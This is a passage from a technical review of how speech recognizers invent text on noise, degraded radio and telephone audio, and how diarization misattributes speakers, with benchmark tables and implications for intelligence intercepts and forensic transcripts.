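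Recognizers built on large language models also write text for noise. On the noise recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each invented text for 25.2% of files and FunASR for 29.3%, after further training on the researchers' data. The paper's own recognizer invented text for 4.5%.

### The SHALLOW benchmark

Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, introduced SHALLOW to separate the harmless slips from the dangerous ones that word error rate lumps together. It gives each transcript four scores: lexical (which words changed), phonetic (how different the result sounds), morphological (grammar and structure) and semantic (meaning). The lexical score is normally

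0.5 × inserted + 0.3 × substituted + 0.2 × deleted

where each term is a share of the words, so an added word costs more than a missing one.

In one of their medical examples, a patient said "I can not rotate my neck" and the recognizer dropped the "not". Missing one word out of six gives a word error rate of about 17% and a lexical score of only 3.3 out of 100, but the semantic score was 60.8. When the recognizer split "lightheaded" into two words, the word error rate was 67% and the semantic score was 8.5. Unlike the word error rate, the semantic score correctly ranks the dropped "not" as the more serious error.

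SHALLOW is less convincing on invented content itself. One of the researchers' artificial examples adds "with magical stones" to "They are playing chess outside" and gets a lexical score of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another turns "They joined us for dinner" into "They came over to eat with us" and scores 0.38. The lexical score is meant to catch fabricated words, yet it penalizes the harmless paraphrase twice as much as the invention. The semantic score correctly penalizes the invention more, but only by a small margin, at 0.29 against 0.17 for the paraphrase.

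Koudounas and colleagues scored 12 recognizers on ten sets of English recordings. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest word error rate, 12.07%, while Qwen2.5-Omni had the best lexical and semantic scores. Whisper large-v3 and Canary had nearly the same word error rate, 14.20% and 14.26%, but Whisper's lexical score was worse, 6.74 against 5.43. These gaps are modest, and the semantic score relies on English-language tools. The results can help a service choose a recognizer for English, but it needs more help with other languages.

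### Languages other than English

A recognizer invents more when recordings differ more from its training data. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, ran 20 recognizers on English recordings from courtrooms, clinics, homes and air traffic control, and used GPT-4o mini to compare each transcript with the reference. They also measured how much each set of recordings differed from ordinary audiobook speech, and found a correlation of 0.91 between that difference and the rate of invention. In one case, Whisper's medium model transcribed a lawyer's page reference as "How much is the tail?"

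In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar automatic judge in four languages. In one test, they cut recordings off mid-sentence or mid-word, as happens when an intercept drops out. The table gives the percentage of transcripts with invented meaning.

| System | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.7 | 16.9 | 25.6 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 11.1 |
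| GPT-4o Transcribe | 12.4 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 12.6 |
| Scribe V1 | 10.9 | 30.5 | 38.5 | 15.7 |
| Nova 2 | 7.8 | 38.1 | 37.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 37.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.7 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 12.9 |

Every system did best in English. The judge reads only text, so some of these "inventions" are probably bad mishearings, but mishearings alone are unlikely to explain the pattern. Even in English, the rates were high for very short remarks, ranging from 20.5% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 38.5% for Scribe.

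The researchers inserted three or five bursts of noise, each lasting less than half a second, into conversations. This raised the character error rate, averaged over the seven systems, by 10 percentage points in Chinese and by about 120 in Japanese and Korean. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, so most of the words were still audible.

All four of these languages have plenty of training data. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages and measured a character error rate of 1% for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 144% for Somali, 158% for Khmer and 181% for Amharic. Wrong and missing characters together can't exceed the length of the reference transcript, so at 181%, added characters must equal at least 81% of that length. Some of the added text may be loops or text in the wrong script, but either way nobody should search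 such a transcript for evidence.

### Settings that reduce invention, and what they cost

The most effective step is to run a voice activity detector first and pass only the stretches where it finds speech to the recognizer. Barański and colleagues tested this in 2025 on clear speech with other sounds added before or after it. They counted a transcript as containing an invention if it repeated text in a loop or included a phrase from their list.

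| Method | Transcripts with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own silence-skipping option, set to 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Loop removal and phrase filter | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then loop removal and filter | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The filter's perfect score means little, because the test looks for the same phrases the filter deletes. The word error rate is more informative, and a good detector does better on it. The weaker WebRTC detector left most of the problem in place, so a vendor's promise of "silence removal" isn't enough.

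However, no later step can recover speech that a detector discards. The speech most at risk is a whisper, a second person in the background, someone who has turned away from the phone, a one-word answer or the end of a sentence as the voice drops. The detector in the 2023 aphasia study classified very weak speech as non-vocal, and Tay and colleagues note that short remarks are especially sensitive to detector errors. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that a detector rejected none of their real speech, but they used audiobooks, whose readers speak clearly. Radio and telephone channels cause further problems. A cautious operator would set the detector to keep doubtful stretches, save the original recording and have a linguist check a sample of what the detector removed.

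Segment length also affects how often Whisper invents text. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 non-speech files to set lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The files contained no speech, but the results for short and cut-off remarks are consistent with these figures. It makes sense to cut at pauses, since the recognizer may complete a word that is cut in the middle, and to keep pieces well above a second and comfortably below Whisper's 30-second limit. Cutting removes context, however, so a name that is clear from the previous sentence may be ambiguous alone.

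Turning off carried-over text prevents an invention in one window from influencing the next, but it makes the transcript somewhat less consistent, for example in how it spells a name. For intercepts, the protection is usually worth the inconsistency.

Recognizers have many decoding settings, but adjusting them gives only limited protection against invention. Beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts at once and is meant to improve accuracy, raised detected inventions from 19.5% with one candidate to 28.2% with five when speech and noise were in separate parts of the file. Using one candidate takes little computation but may slightly reduce accuracy on difficult speech. Operators can also lower the no-speech probability at which Whisper discards a segment. For the medium model, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 cut invention from 29.49% to 13.08%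 of non-speech clips, while the share of real speech wrongly discarded rose from 0.14% to 0.80%. On large-v3, lowering it to 0.5 barely helped. Methods that edit the model's internal state can reduce invention more, but few operators can use them.

For recognizers built on language models, the wording of the instruction is also a setting. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten wordings of the same request to transcribe. In English the wording hardly mattered, but on Chinese children's speech the error rate had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across the ten. An operator should choose one tested wording for each language and not let users write their own.

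The system in use may not offer some of these settings. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't let users control Whisper's no-speech threshold, its two checks for bad output or its carried-over text. A configuration that worked on a researcher's laptop can lose all of these protections when a service moves it to a server.

The operator must also decide whether to transcribe first and then translate, or to have one model turn foreign speech directly into English. Direct translation is simpler and avoids passing transcription errors to a second model. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) covers both tasks, with translation between English and German, Spanish or French, but there is little evidence on which approach invents more. Transcribing first is the better default, mainly because it makes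 errors easier to trace, except perhaps for languages in which the transcript would be worthless. Tay and colleagues defend the written transcript as something people can inspect, search and audit. A linguist can use it to see whether a suspicious English sentence came from the recognizer or the translator, whereas a direct translation can only be compared with the recording.

A low invention rate can be a misleading guide to choosing a model. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had trained it on noise paired with empty transcripts. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the everyday sounds, against 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated something. The training had made it write less often without teaching it to recognize silence. Zolkepli then retrained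 large-v3 on noise together with synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, to teach it both to suppress "thanks for watching" when nobody had said it and to transcribe the phrase when somebody had. Invention on near-silent clips fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. However, the average character error rate over the 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

On the city noises, Whisper's small model invented text for 12.33% of clips and large-v3 for 76.08%, though the small model makes more mistakes on difficult speech. Canary and Parakeet are more accurate than Whisper on some tests, but their current versions cover 25 languages, nearly all European, while Whisper covers 99. For many of the languages that intelligence services care about, Whisper or something derived from it may be the only practical open model, and the operator will have to rely on the detector,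 the segment lengths and a linguist's spot checks.

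## Radio and telephone audio

Most of the tests described so far used speech from a microphone near the speaker. Intercepted speech has usually passed through a telephone network or radio link, which removes or distorts part of the sound. Researchers have published a lot about how many words recognizers get wrong on such audio, but very little about how many they invent.

### What the channel does to speech

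A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Voice radio in the high-frequency (HF) band, which armies use over long distances, carries a narrower range, typically 300 to 2,700 Hz. Much of the sound that distinguishes an "s" from an "f" lies above both limits, so people on the phone often have to use context to tell apart words that differ only in those sounds. A recognizer does much the same, but it relies on word patterns learned from its training text.

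HF signals travel thousands of kilometers by reflecting off the upper atmosphere, usually along several paths at once. *RADE* (Rowe and Valin, 2025), a paper on a new way of sending speech over HF, models two paths whose signals arrive 2 milliseconds apart. The two copies cancel at frequencies spaced 1/0.002 = 500 Hz apart, which leaves four or five gaps in the voice. The gaps drift as the atmosphere changes, and a fade can last for hundreds of milliseconds, long enough to remove a "not". On single sideband, the standard form of HF voice, a slightly mistuned receiver also shifts the whole voice up or down in frequency, which makes the speaker sound like a duck. An error of more than about 10 Hz makes speech harder to understand.

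Digital radios and mobile phones compress speech with a codec. A low-rate codec sends only a description of the sound, such as its pitch and spectrum, and the receiver reconstructs the speech from it. As the signal weakens, analog speech gets noisier, but most digital links work well until they fail abruptly. Near the point of failure, damaged data may come out as speech-like sounds that nobody made, and a recognizer may well transcribe them.

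Push-to-talk radio, where people take turns transmitting, has its own problems. The errors in this table are predictions based on how recognizers work, because few studies have measured them separately.

| Cause | Effect on the recording | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker starts before the channel opens | The first word is missing | "Don't cross the bridge" becomes "Cross the bridge" |
| Squelch, which mutes the receiver between transmissions | A burst of noise as it opens or closes | A short word or stock phrase that nobody said |
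| Turns of only a few seconds | Little context | A guess that owes more to the training text |
| Two people transmit at once | One voice hides the other, or both become garbled | A missing turn, or one sentence made from two |
| Call signs, slang and code words | Ordinary words in odd combinations | A more common phrase |

A radio channel may also be empty most of the time. *Open Range Pitch Tracking for Carrier Frequency Difference Estimation* (2021) describes 23.5 hours of experimental recordings from amateur HF radio, of which about 3.5 hours contained speech. Whisper tends to produce stock phrases from audio like the other 85%, so a speech detector matters more for these recordings than for most phone calls.

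Software can misidentify the language of a short, noisy transmission before speech recognition starts. Cornaggia-Urrigshardt, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Language Recognition for SSB modulated HF Radio Signals of Short Duration*, warn that the language of such signals may be hard to identify reliably. A program that labels a Ukrainian transmission as Russian may then pass it to a recognizer that can write only Russian.

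### Chicago police radio

The most informative public study of two-way radio is *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected human transcripts of 62,080 Chicago police transmissions, which total 46.2 hours and average 2.7 seconds each.

People also found this audio hard to transcribe. When the researchers scored annotators' transcripts of the same recordings against each other, professional transcribers had a median word error rate of 25.9% and the other annotators 28.9%. Somebody had marked a stretch as unintelligible in about 13% of the transmissions, and annotators disagreed about that mark more often than about any word.

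The researchers also counted each recognizer's substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, which few radio studies do. These are some of their results, as percentages of the words in the reference transcript.

| Recognizer | Word error rate | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 51.4 | 26.2 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| Nvidia Parakeet transducer | 50.8 | 19.9 | 28.1 | 2.8 |
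| Nvidia CTC model | 53.8 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia CTC model after fine-tuning | 27.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 4.0 |

Whisper and the Parakeet transducer have almost the same word error rate, but they would cause an analyst very different problems. For every 100 words in the reference, Whisper added 14, while Parakeet added fewer than three and left out 28.

Not all of Whisper's extra words were inventions. Its most common confusions included "twenty" for "two", "thirty" for "three" and "and" for "zero". Whisper probably wrote many numbers as digits, which the scoring software then spelled out in the wrong style. If an officer said "one zero five" and Whisper wrote "105", the software might turn that into "one hundred and five", and the score would include an extra word even though Whisper had got the number right. Someone would have to listen to the recordings to find out how much of the 14%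 was invented.

Fine-tuning means further training on recordings like those the model will have to transcribe. It halved the CTC model's word error rate, to roughly the level at which the human transcribers disagreed. This comparison is loose, because the transcribers heard long stretches of audio and the models processed one transmission at a time. Insertions, the words the model added, fell much less, from 4.4% to 4.0%.

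### Air traffic control and accents

Air traffic control speech should be easier to transcribe because pilots and controllers use standard phrases, but accents still cause problems. Wee, Wong and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, fine-tuned Whisper on 37 hours of speech with Southeast Asian accents (*Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, 2025). They suggest using such models for surveillance of radio channels, partly to reduce reliance on "scarce language experts". They tested their models and others on three collections of air traffic speech, with these word error rates:

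| Model | Southeast Asian accents | ATCO2 (real traffic, several airports) | ATCOSIM (simulated, European accents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 122.6% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Whisper small, fine-tuned in Singapore | 9.8% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 93.4% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 55.3% | 37.6% | 46.3% |

The small model's word error rate of 122.6% means it added at least 22 words for every 100 spoken, but the rate doesn't show whether the extra words came from invented sentences, repetition loops or differences in number formatting.

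The impressive 9.8% came from test recordings in the same internal repository as the training recordings. On the other two collections, the same model got more than half the words wrong. A service that fine-tuned a model on one air force's traffic and then used it on another's could expect a similar drop in accuracy.

Later systems still make many errors. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) reports a word error rate of 16.70% for a recognizer built on a language model. In *ATCCaps* (2026), a fine-tuned Whisper model had a rate of 14.85%, and the remaining errors often involved long call signs and place names, the words an intelligence analyst is most likely to need. A model shared on the site Hugging Face had a rate of 0.43% in a 2024 competition, but the competition used noisy, radio-sounding commands for controlling a turret, and a narrow set of commands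 is much easier to transcribe than real traffic.

Chung's system also checks whether pilots correctly repeat back the controller's instructions. The same check could help with intercepts. If a number appears in both an order and the reply, that is some evidence that it was actually spoken, provided the software did not carry text over from one transmission to the next.

### Tests on HF and digital radio

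Rowe and Valin passed 500 samples of read English through simulated HF channels and had Whisper transcribe them. FreeDV's *Testing RADE with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), a developer's post about the same line of tests, reports that on a fading single-sideband channel the word error rate fell to 10% only when the signal was 12 decibels above the noise, or about 16 times as powerful. Skilled operators can use single sideband at 0 decibels, where the signal is no stronger than the noise. They usually send simpler messages than the test sentences and repeat their call signs, so the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage over Whisper. Even so, Whisper will probably fail on some transmissions that the intended listener understood.

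The study closest to military interception is *Analyzing the Impact of HF-Specific Signal Degradation on Automatic Speech Recognition*, a 2024 paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE by Fritz, Cornaggia-Urrigshardt and colleagues. They note that analog radio is still an important part of military communications and that progress in speech recognition does not carry over directly to reconnaissance. They tested a modern recognizer under various channel conditions, distortions and tuning errors, and measured word and character error rates, which do not separate invented text from other errors.

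*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) compared human listeners with speech recognizers on digital radio audio. A synthetic voice read 60 license plates in the NATO alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo" and so on). The researchers encoded the recordings with either P.25 Phase 2, a codec for public-safety radio, or AMR wideband, and damaged the data in bursts of different lengths. Twenty-nine people recruited online heard each recording once. They did better than Google's recognizer under every condition. Whisper came close to them only with the shortest bursts, and the gap grew as the bursts got longer.

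Most of these people were not trained radio users, which makes their lead over the software more striking. But they knew exactly what kind of message to expect, and they always heard the same voice.

The researchers gave the software similar help. A program compared each word in the machine transcript with the NATO alphabet and chose the most similar entry. One of its scores for a transcribed word w and an alphabet word a was

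score = 1 − d(w, a) / (length of the longer word)

where d is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into the other. This sensibly corrects "gulf" to "golf", with a score of 0.75. But the program always chose an entry, however poor the match. "Okay", which recognizers often invent, is closest to "xray", with a score of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so an invented "okay" could become an X in a license plate. Software that matches intercepts to a list of known call signs could hide inventions in the same way unless it can also answer "none of these".

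### Military programs and battlefield radio

The US government has worked on difficult audio for decades but has mostly not published how well the resulting systems perform on intercepts. The Intercept reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has openly funded speech recognition since the early 1970s. Its Robust Automatic Transcription of Speech (RATS) program dealt with "noisy or degraded speech signals that are important to military intelligence". In 2011, IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, announced the Babel program to develop speech recognition that could be quickly applied to any language, so that analysts could search large amounts of recorded speech. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, complained in a 2009 assessment that the results of DARPA's evaluations were not public.

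No error rates for recognizers on Russian or Ukrainian battlefield radio appear to be public. In *A New Era of Warfare*, the American AI company Primer describes how it collected Russian military transmissions from internet-connected receivers. Its software reduced the noise, discarded recordings that contained music or no Russian speakers, transcribed the rest and translated the text into English, which human experts then reviewed. Primer's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* quotes WIRED's report that the company retrained some models to recognize slang for vehicles and weapons. The design is sensible, but a description of it is little evidence of how often the system fails. The nearest public benchmark in Russian, from *Research on the impact of network degradation on automatic speech recognition models*, simulates unstable internet connections rather than radio.

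Intercepted radio traffic is often hard to interpret because speakers use code. The Los Angeles Times article *Detecting Russian 'carrots' and 'tea bags'* (2024) describes a Russian order to "Brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange." A Ukrainian soldier who had spent months listening to such messages knew that it meant firing five Chinese-made shells at a particular position. Even a perfect transcript would puzzle someone who didn't know the code, and software that favors common phrasing might alter or drop "on 38 orange", which identifies the target.

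Call signs are difficult for a similar reason. In an exchange from March 2022, reprinted by Predictive Analytics World, a soldier says, "Vostok, I am Sneg 02." *Vostok* means "east" and *Sneg* means "snow". If a translator turns *Vostok* into "east", an analyst could mistake a person for a direction.

### Covert recordings and suggested transcripts

Hidden microphones often record people who are far away, muffled or whispering. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports a test in which 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper in a soundproof studio. For a version of OpenAI's Whisper with a speech detector in front of it, the word error rate rose from 1.0% on normal speech to 42.9% on whispered speech, and nearly all the errors were missing words. Two other versions of Whisper had error rates of only 2.1% and 11.5% on the whispered clips, and the study attributes the larger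 loss to the detector. It would be safer to transcribe covert recordings both with and without the detector and have a linguist listen wherever the results differ.

Debbie Loakes, a forensic phonetician at the University of Melbourne, tested automatic speech recognizers on indistinct audio of the kind used in court and found them too unreliable to produce transcripts for evidence. Her colleague Helen Fraser has shown in experiments that listeners who can make out little by themselves often hear the words of a suggested transcript once they have read it, even when those words are wrong.

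Fraser's finding is a serious problem for the usual safeguard, in which a linguist checks the machine's text against the recording. A linguist who reads "the weapons are in the car" and then plays a stretch of mumbling may hear those words and approve them. The reporter then has what looks like independent confirmation, although the machine's text led the linguist to hear the words. The experiments tested transcripts suggested by people, but there is no obvious reason why a machine's text would have less influence, especially after a morning of accurate transcripts.

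The remedy is for the linguist to listen first, write down what is audible and mark what isn't, and only then look at the machine's text. If the two versions differ, a second linguist who has seen neither can listen. This is slow, so a service would probably have to reserve it for the passages that a report depends on.

### Fine-tuning, enhancement and marking speech as unintelligible

Fine-tuning on one's own traffic has the best evidence behind it and doesn't always need much data. The Chicago models trained on 33 hours of transmissions, but fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 on only two hours of ATCO2 halved its error rate on that collection. The best Chicago model did nearly as well on two police zones left out of its training data, with error rates of about 30%. But those officers worked for the same department. A military opponent can change its call signs and code words, so linguists would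 have to keep transcribing new traffic to keep the model useful.

The training transcripts also matter. Chicago annotators put words in brackets when they were only 50 to 90% sure of them, and the researchers removed the brackets before training, so their models learned from some guesses as if they were certain. A service that wants to limit invention should probably leave passages with bracketed words out of the training data. A model that has learned a unit's usual phrases may also write them when the sound is too poor to support any transcription, though none of these studies measured this risk.

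The case for cleaning up the audio first is weaker. Srivastava and colleagues found only a weak relationship between estimated sound quality and errors, and concluded that noise removal was unlikely to help much. This evidence is indirect, because a program estimated the quality and the study didn't test noise removal. The HF simulations show that noise can matter a great deal, but on police radio, jargon and very short turns may matter more. Wee and colleagues reduced noise by turning down sound that fell below a threshold in each frequency band, but they also cite studies in which such processing made recognition worse. It can remove faint consonants along with the hiss. It is sensible to compare results with and without enhancement on a sample of one's own recordings, and to keep the originals for linguists to check against.

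Human transcribers can write "unintelligible", but Whisper and Nvidia's models have no such entry in their vocabularies, so they must write something else or nothing. Srivastava and colleagues trained some models that could use the mark, and these often put it in place of clear words such as "four" and "the". For intercepts, this may be a reasonable tradeoff, because an unnecessary mark takes a linguist only a few seconds to check, whereas nobody may ever question a fluent guess. But if half the transcript is marks, analysts will stop checking them. Translation must also preserve the marks, or the analyst will get a smooth English sentence with no sign of the gap.

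## Deciding who said what

A transcript can have every word right and still incriminate the wrong person. Suppose three men, Anton, Boris and Viktor, are talking in a car. Anton asks whether anyone can move the rifles, and Boris says, "Yes, tonight." If software labels the answer as Viktor's, the word error rate is still zero, and a good translation will repeat the mistake in English. A linguist who checks only the wording will find nothing to correct, because only the speaker's name is wrong.

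Readers sometimes catch such errors because they make no sense. In July 2026 an Indiana appeals court criticized the transcript of a drug trial that had ended in a 40-year sentence. According to Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), the transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the judge, and an objection that presumably came from the defense to the bailiff. The court suspected generative AI but did not establish that anyone had used it. 404 Media's headline, *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*, is firmer than the court was. A closing argument from the judge looks absurd because people in a courtroom have fixed roles, but any of the three men in the car might have agreed to move the rifles.

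### How diarization works

Diarization software usually starts by finding the stretches of a recording that contain speech. It cuts them into short pieces and converts each piece into a voice fingerprint, which engineers call a speaker embedding. This is a list of numbers from a neural network trained to give similar lists to pieces of the same person's speech. A common way to compare two fingerprints, a and b, is

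similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is close to 1 when the voices are alike. The software then clusters similar fingerprints, and each cluster becomes "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on.

When two people talk at once in a piece of audio, its fingerprint may match neither of them. Many newer systems therefore use a neural network that estimates, moment by moment, which speakers are active, and it can mark two at the same time. But Kumar, Paturi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEAL* that an ordinary speech recognizer picks up only one person's words at a time, so the software may detect two speakers but be unable to tell whose words the recognizer transcribed.

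The last step matches speaker labels to words by their times. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) describes a method that assigns a word to a speaker if it starts within one of that speaker's segments. A word that falls in no segment is labeled "Unknown", and the software transcribes that stretch of audio again. It keeps the word only if the two transcripts are at least 90% similar. This could also serve as a quick check for invented content, because a word where the diarizer found no speaker may be one that nobody spoke, and Whisper's inventions often change from run to run. The check would miss an invention that came out the same both times.

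Even small timing errors at this step can lose a whole word. Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, tested five diarization systems and found that the stretches of speech they missed averaged about 350 milliseconds, long enough for a "yes" or a "no", and were mostly at the edges of longer turns.

### Speaker labels, names and phone numbers

"Speaker 2" means only that the software has attributed all the lines with that label to the same unnamed person. Speaker identification compares the voice with stored samples from known people and can replace the label with a name such as "Boris". A phone number or radio call sign identifies a piece of equipment or a post, not the person speaking, because anyone may pick up the phone or take over the radio.

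People share phones, so an intercept system that labels everything said at one end of the line with the subscriber's name will sometimes attribute someone else's words to the subscriber. In CALLHOME, a collection of telephone conversations in five languages, calls with three or more speakers made up about a quarter of the hours, by Lanzendörfer and colleagues' count.

*SpeakerLM* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that transcribes speech and can also name speakers from stored voice samples. On recordings of Mandarin meetings, naming errors added 1.59 percentage points to the character error rate when the stored voices were exactly those of the people present. This rose only to 1.75 points when the researchers added the voices of 1 to 50 other people.

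This is a good result, but in both setups everyone who spoke was on the list. An intelligence service also has to deal with strangers, and the right answer for a stranger is "none of these". Suppose a system wrongly matches a stranger to any given stored voice 0.1% of the time. Against 1,000 stored voices, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

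A longer watch list therefore needs a stricter threshold for a match, which in turn means missing more of the people on it.

### Measuring errors of attribution

The standard measure is the diarization error rate, which dates from a US government evaluation in 2003, according to *The Conversational Short-phrase Speaker Diarization (CSSD) Task* (2022). Its formula is

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + confused speech) / total speech

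where each term is a length of time. False alarms are stretches that the software wrongly labels as speech, and confused speech is speech that it gives to the wrong person. If a recording contains 600 seconds of speech, and the software misses 12 seconds, adds 6 and confuses 30, the rate is 48/600, or 8%.

Suppose the software also attributes a three-second "yes, tonight" to the wrong man. That adds 3/600, or 0.5 percentage points, to the error rate, the same as three seconds about the weather would. Many evaluators also ignore a margin around each change of speaker, because human annotators can't place the boundary exactly. With a margin of a quarter of a second on each side, a "yes" that lasts less than half a second doesn't count at all. The CSSD paper proposes a version that weights every utterance equally, regardless of length. This helps with short answers, but the "yes, tonight" still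 counts no more than a "hello".

Other measures score words and speakers together. The most widely used is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER. *Listening to Multi-talker Conversations* (2024) explains how it is computed. The method joins all of each speaker's words, in both the reference and the machine transcript, then tries every pairing of the machine's speakers with the real ones and keeps the pairing with the lowest word error rate. A word under the wrong speaker usually counts as two errors, a deletion for the person who said it and an insertion for the person credited with it.

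Subtracting the ordinary word error rate from cpWER gives roughly the error that comes from attributing words to the wrong speaker, which *SoulX-Transcriber* (2026) calls the speaker attribution gap. The simpler word-level diarization error rate was originally the share of correctly recognized words that carry the wrong speaker's label, according to *On Speaker Attribution with SURT* (2024).

If the 600 seconds of speech contain 1,000 words, and the software's only mistake is attributing "yes, tonight" to Viktor, the scores are as follows.

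| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0 / 1,000 | 0% |
| Word-level diarization error rate | 2 / 1,000 | 0.2% |
| cpWER | (2 deleted + 2 inserted) / 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Diarization error rate | 3 / 600 | 0.5% |

None of these figures looks alarming, but the last two don't reflect a complete swap of speakers. Because "Speaker 1" is an arbitrary label, scoring software matches labels to speakers in whichever way gives the best score, so a transcript that swaps Boris and Viktor throughout can still get a perfect score. The swap does harm when somebody attaches names to the labels. Yin and colleagues' score for named speakers avoids this problem by comparing the words under each name directly. A service that puts names in its reports should ask for this kind of score.

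### Current results

On telephone calls, even the best systems mislabel or miss a noticeable share of the speech. Lanzendörfer and colleagues' results for German, Japanese and Spanish are the most relevant here because they come only from telephone calls. The table gives the diarization error rates in percent.

| System | German | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyannoteAI (commercial) | 8.3 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
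| Sortformer v2 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 21.1 |
| DiariZen | 11.6 | 15.6 | 19.1 |
| Pyannote 3.1 (free) | 19.0 | 28.8 | 27.3 |

The researchers did not tune the systems, so an expert might get better results from them. They attribute the differences between languages mainly to a shortage of labeled recordings, and that shortage would be worse for Pashto or Somali. *Indic DiarBench* (2026) tests systems that transcribe and diarize together. It covers the 22 scheduled languages of India, but not every commercial service it includes supports all of them.

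Short turns are much harder to attribute than these averages suggest. In the telephone interviews studied in *Language Modelling for Speaker Diarization in Telephonic Interviews* (2025), the baseline system assigned the wrong speaker to more than half the words in turns of under six words. With two people on the line, guessing at random would work about as well. A short turn contains too little sound to identify a voice reliably, yet people use short turns to agree, refuse and confirm. Systems that also used the wording reduced the error to between 9% and 16%.

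Overlapping speech is the other weak point. Li, Tian and Watanabe (2026), in *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization*, used a speech language model to label the speakers in AMI, a collection of English-language meetings. Their best version had an error rate of 12.3% where one person was speaking. Where several were, the rate was 46.0%, mostly because the model missed one of the voices. Using several microphones helps a great deal, because sound reaches each of them at a slightly different time. *Spatio-spectral diarization of meetings by combining TDOA-based segmentation and speaker embedding-based clustering* (2025) reports error rates of 4% to 5% on overlapping speech with several microphones, against 25% to 30% for single-channel systems in other studies. The recordings may not be comparable, but the gap is large. Several microphones could be an option for a planted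 listening device, but not for a phone intercept.

Accuracy on far-field recordings, made with a microphone across the room, depends heavily on the type of system. On such recordings of Mandarin meetings, Li and colleagues' model had an error rate of 22.8%. They cite 11.4% for the best specialized diarizer, though the test conditions differed somewhat.

When the number of speakers is unknown, software can merge two people into one, which attributes both people's words to a single speaker, or split one person into two, which adds a speaker who doesn't exist. *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (2026) measures the counting error as the number of speakers the system returns minus the true number, so a merge gives −1 and a split gives +1. A recording with one of each scores zero, so a score of zero doesn't mean the system identified the speakers correctly.

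Some systems can also handle only a limited number of speakers. The Sortformer models handle up to four, and in Lanzendörfer and colleagues' tests their error rates were about 23% on recordings with five or more. PyannoteAI's error rate was 6.6% on those recordings and 9.9% on recordings with two speakers. It probably did better on the recordings with more speakers because most of them came from television programs and press events, where people rarely talk over each other, while most of the two-speaker recordings were phone calls.

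### Language models that assign words to speakers

Speech language models can label speakers directly, but they have trouble labeling them consistently. Li and colleagues' model processed meetings in 30-second pieces, and "Speaker 1" in one piece might be "Speaker 3" in the next. Its raw error rate was 66.3%, which fell to 24.4% after separate software linked the pieces by voice. *A Unified Speech LLM for Diarization and Speech Recognition in Multilingual Conversations* (2025) describes the same weakness, in which wrong labels in later turns cascade through a conversation.

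More worryingly, these models may attribute words to whoever seems more likely to have said them. Lee, Park and colleagues tested 20 models for this in *HEAR Who Said What* (2026). In one task, the model read a line from a conversation and chose which of five other lines the same person had spoken. The researchers then made a second version of each recording, replacing the voice on one of the relevant lines with a clone of another speaker's. The words stayed the same but the correct answer changed, so a model that ignored the voices would get at least one version wrong. These are some of the results, in percent.

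| Model | Original correct | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o audio | 80.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 71.4 | 17.3 |
| A2R (the researchers' own) | 91.6 | 70.8 |
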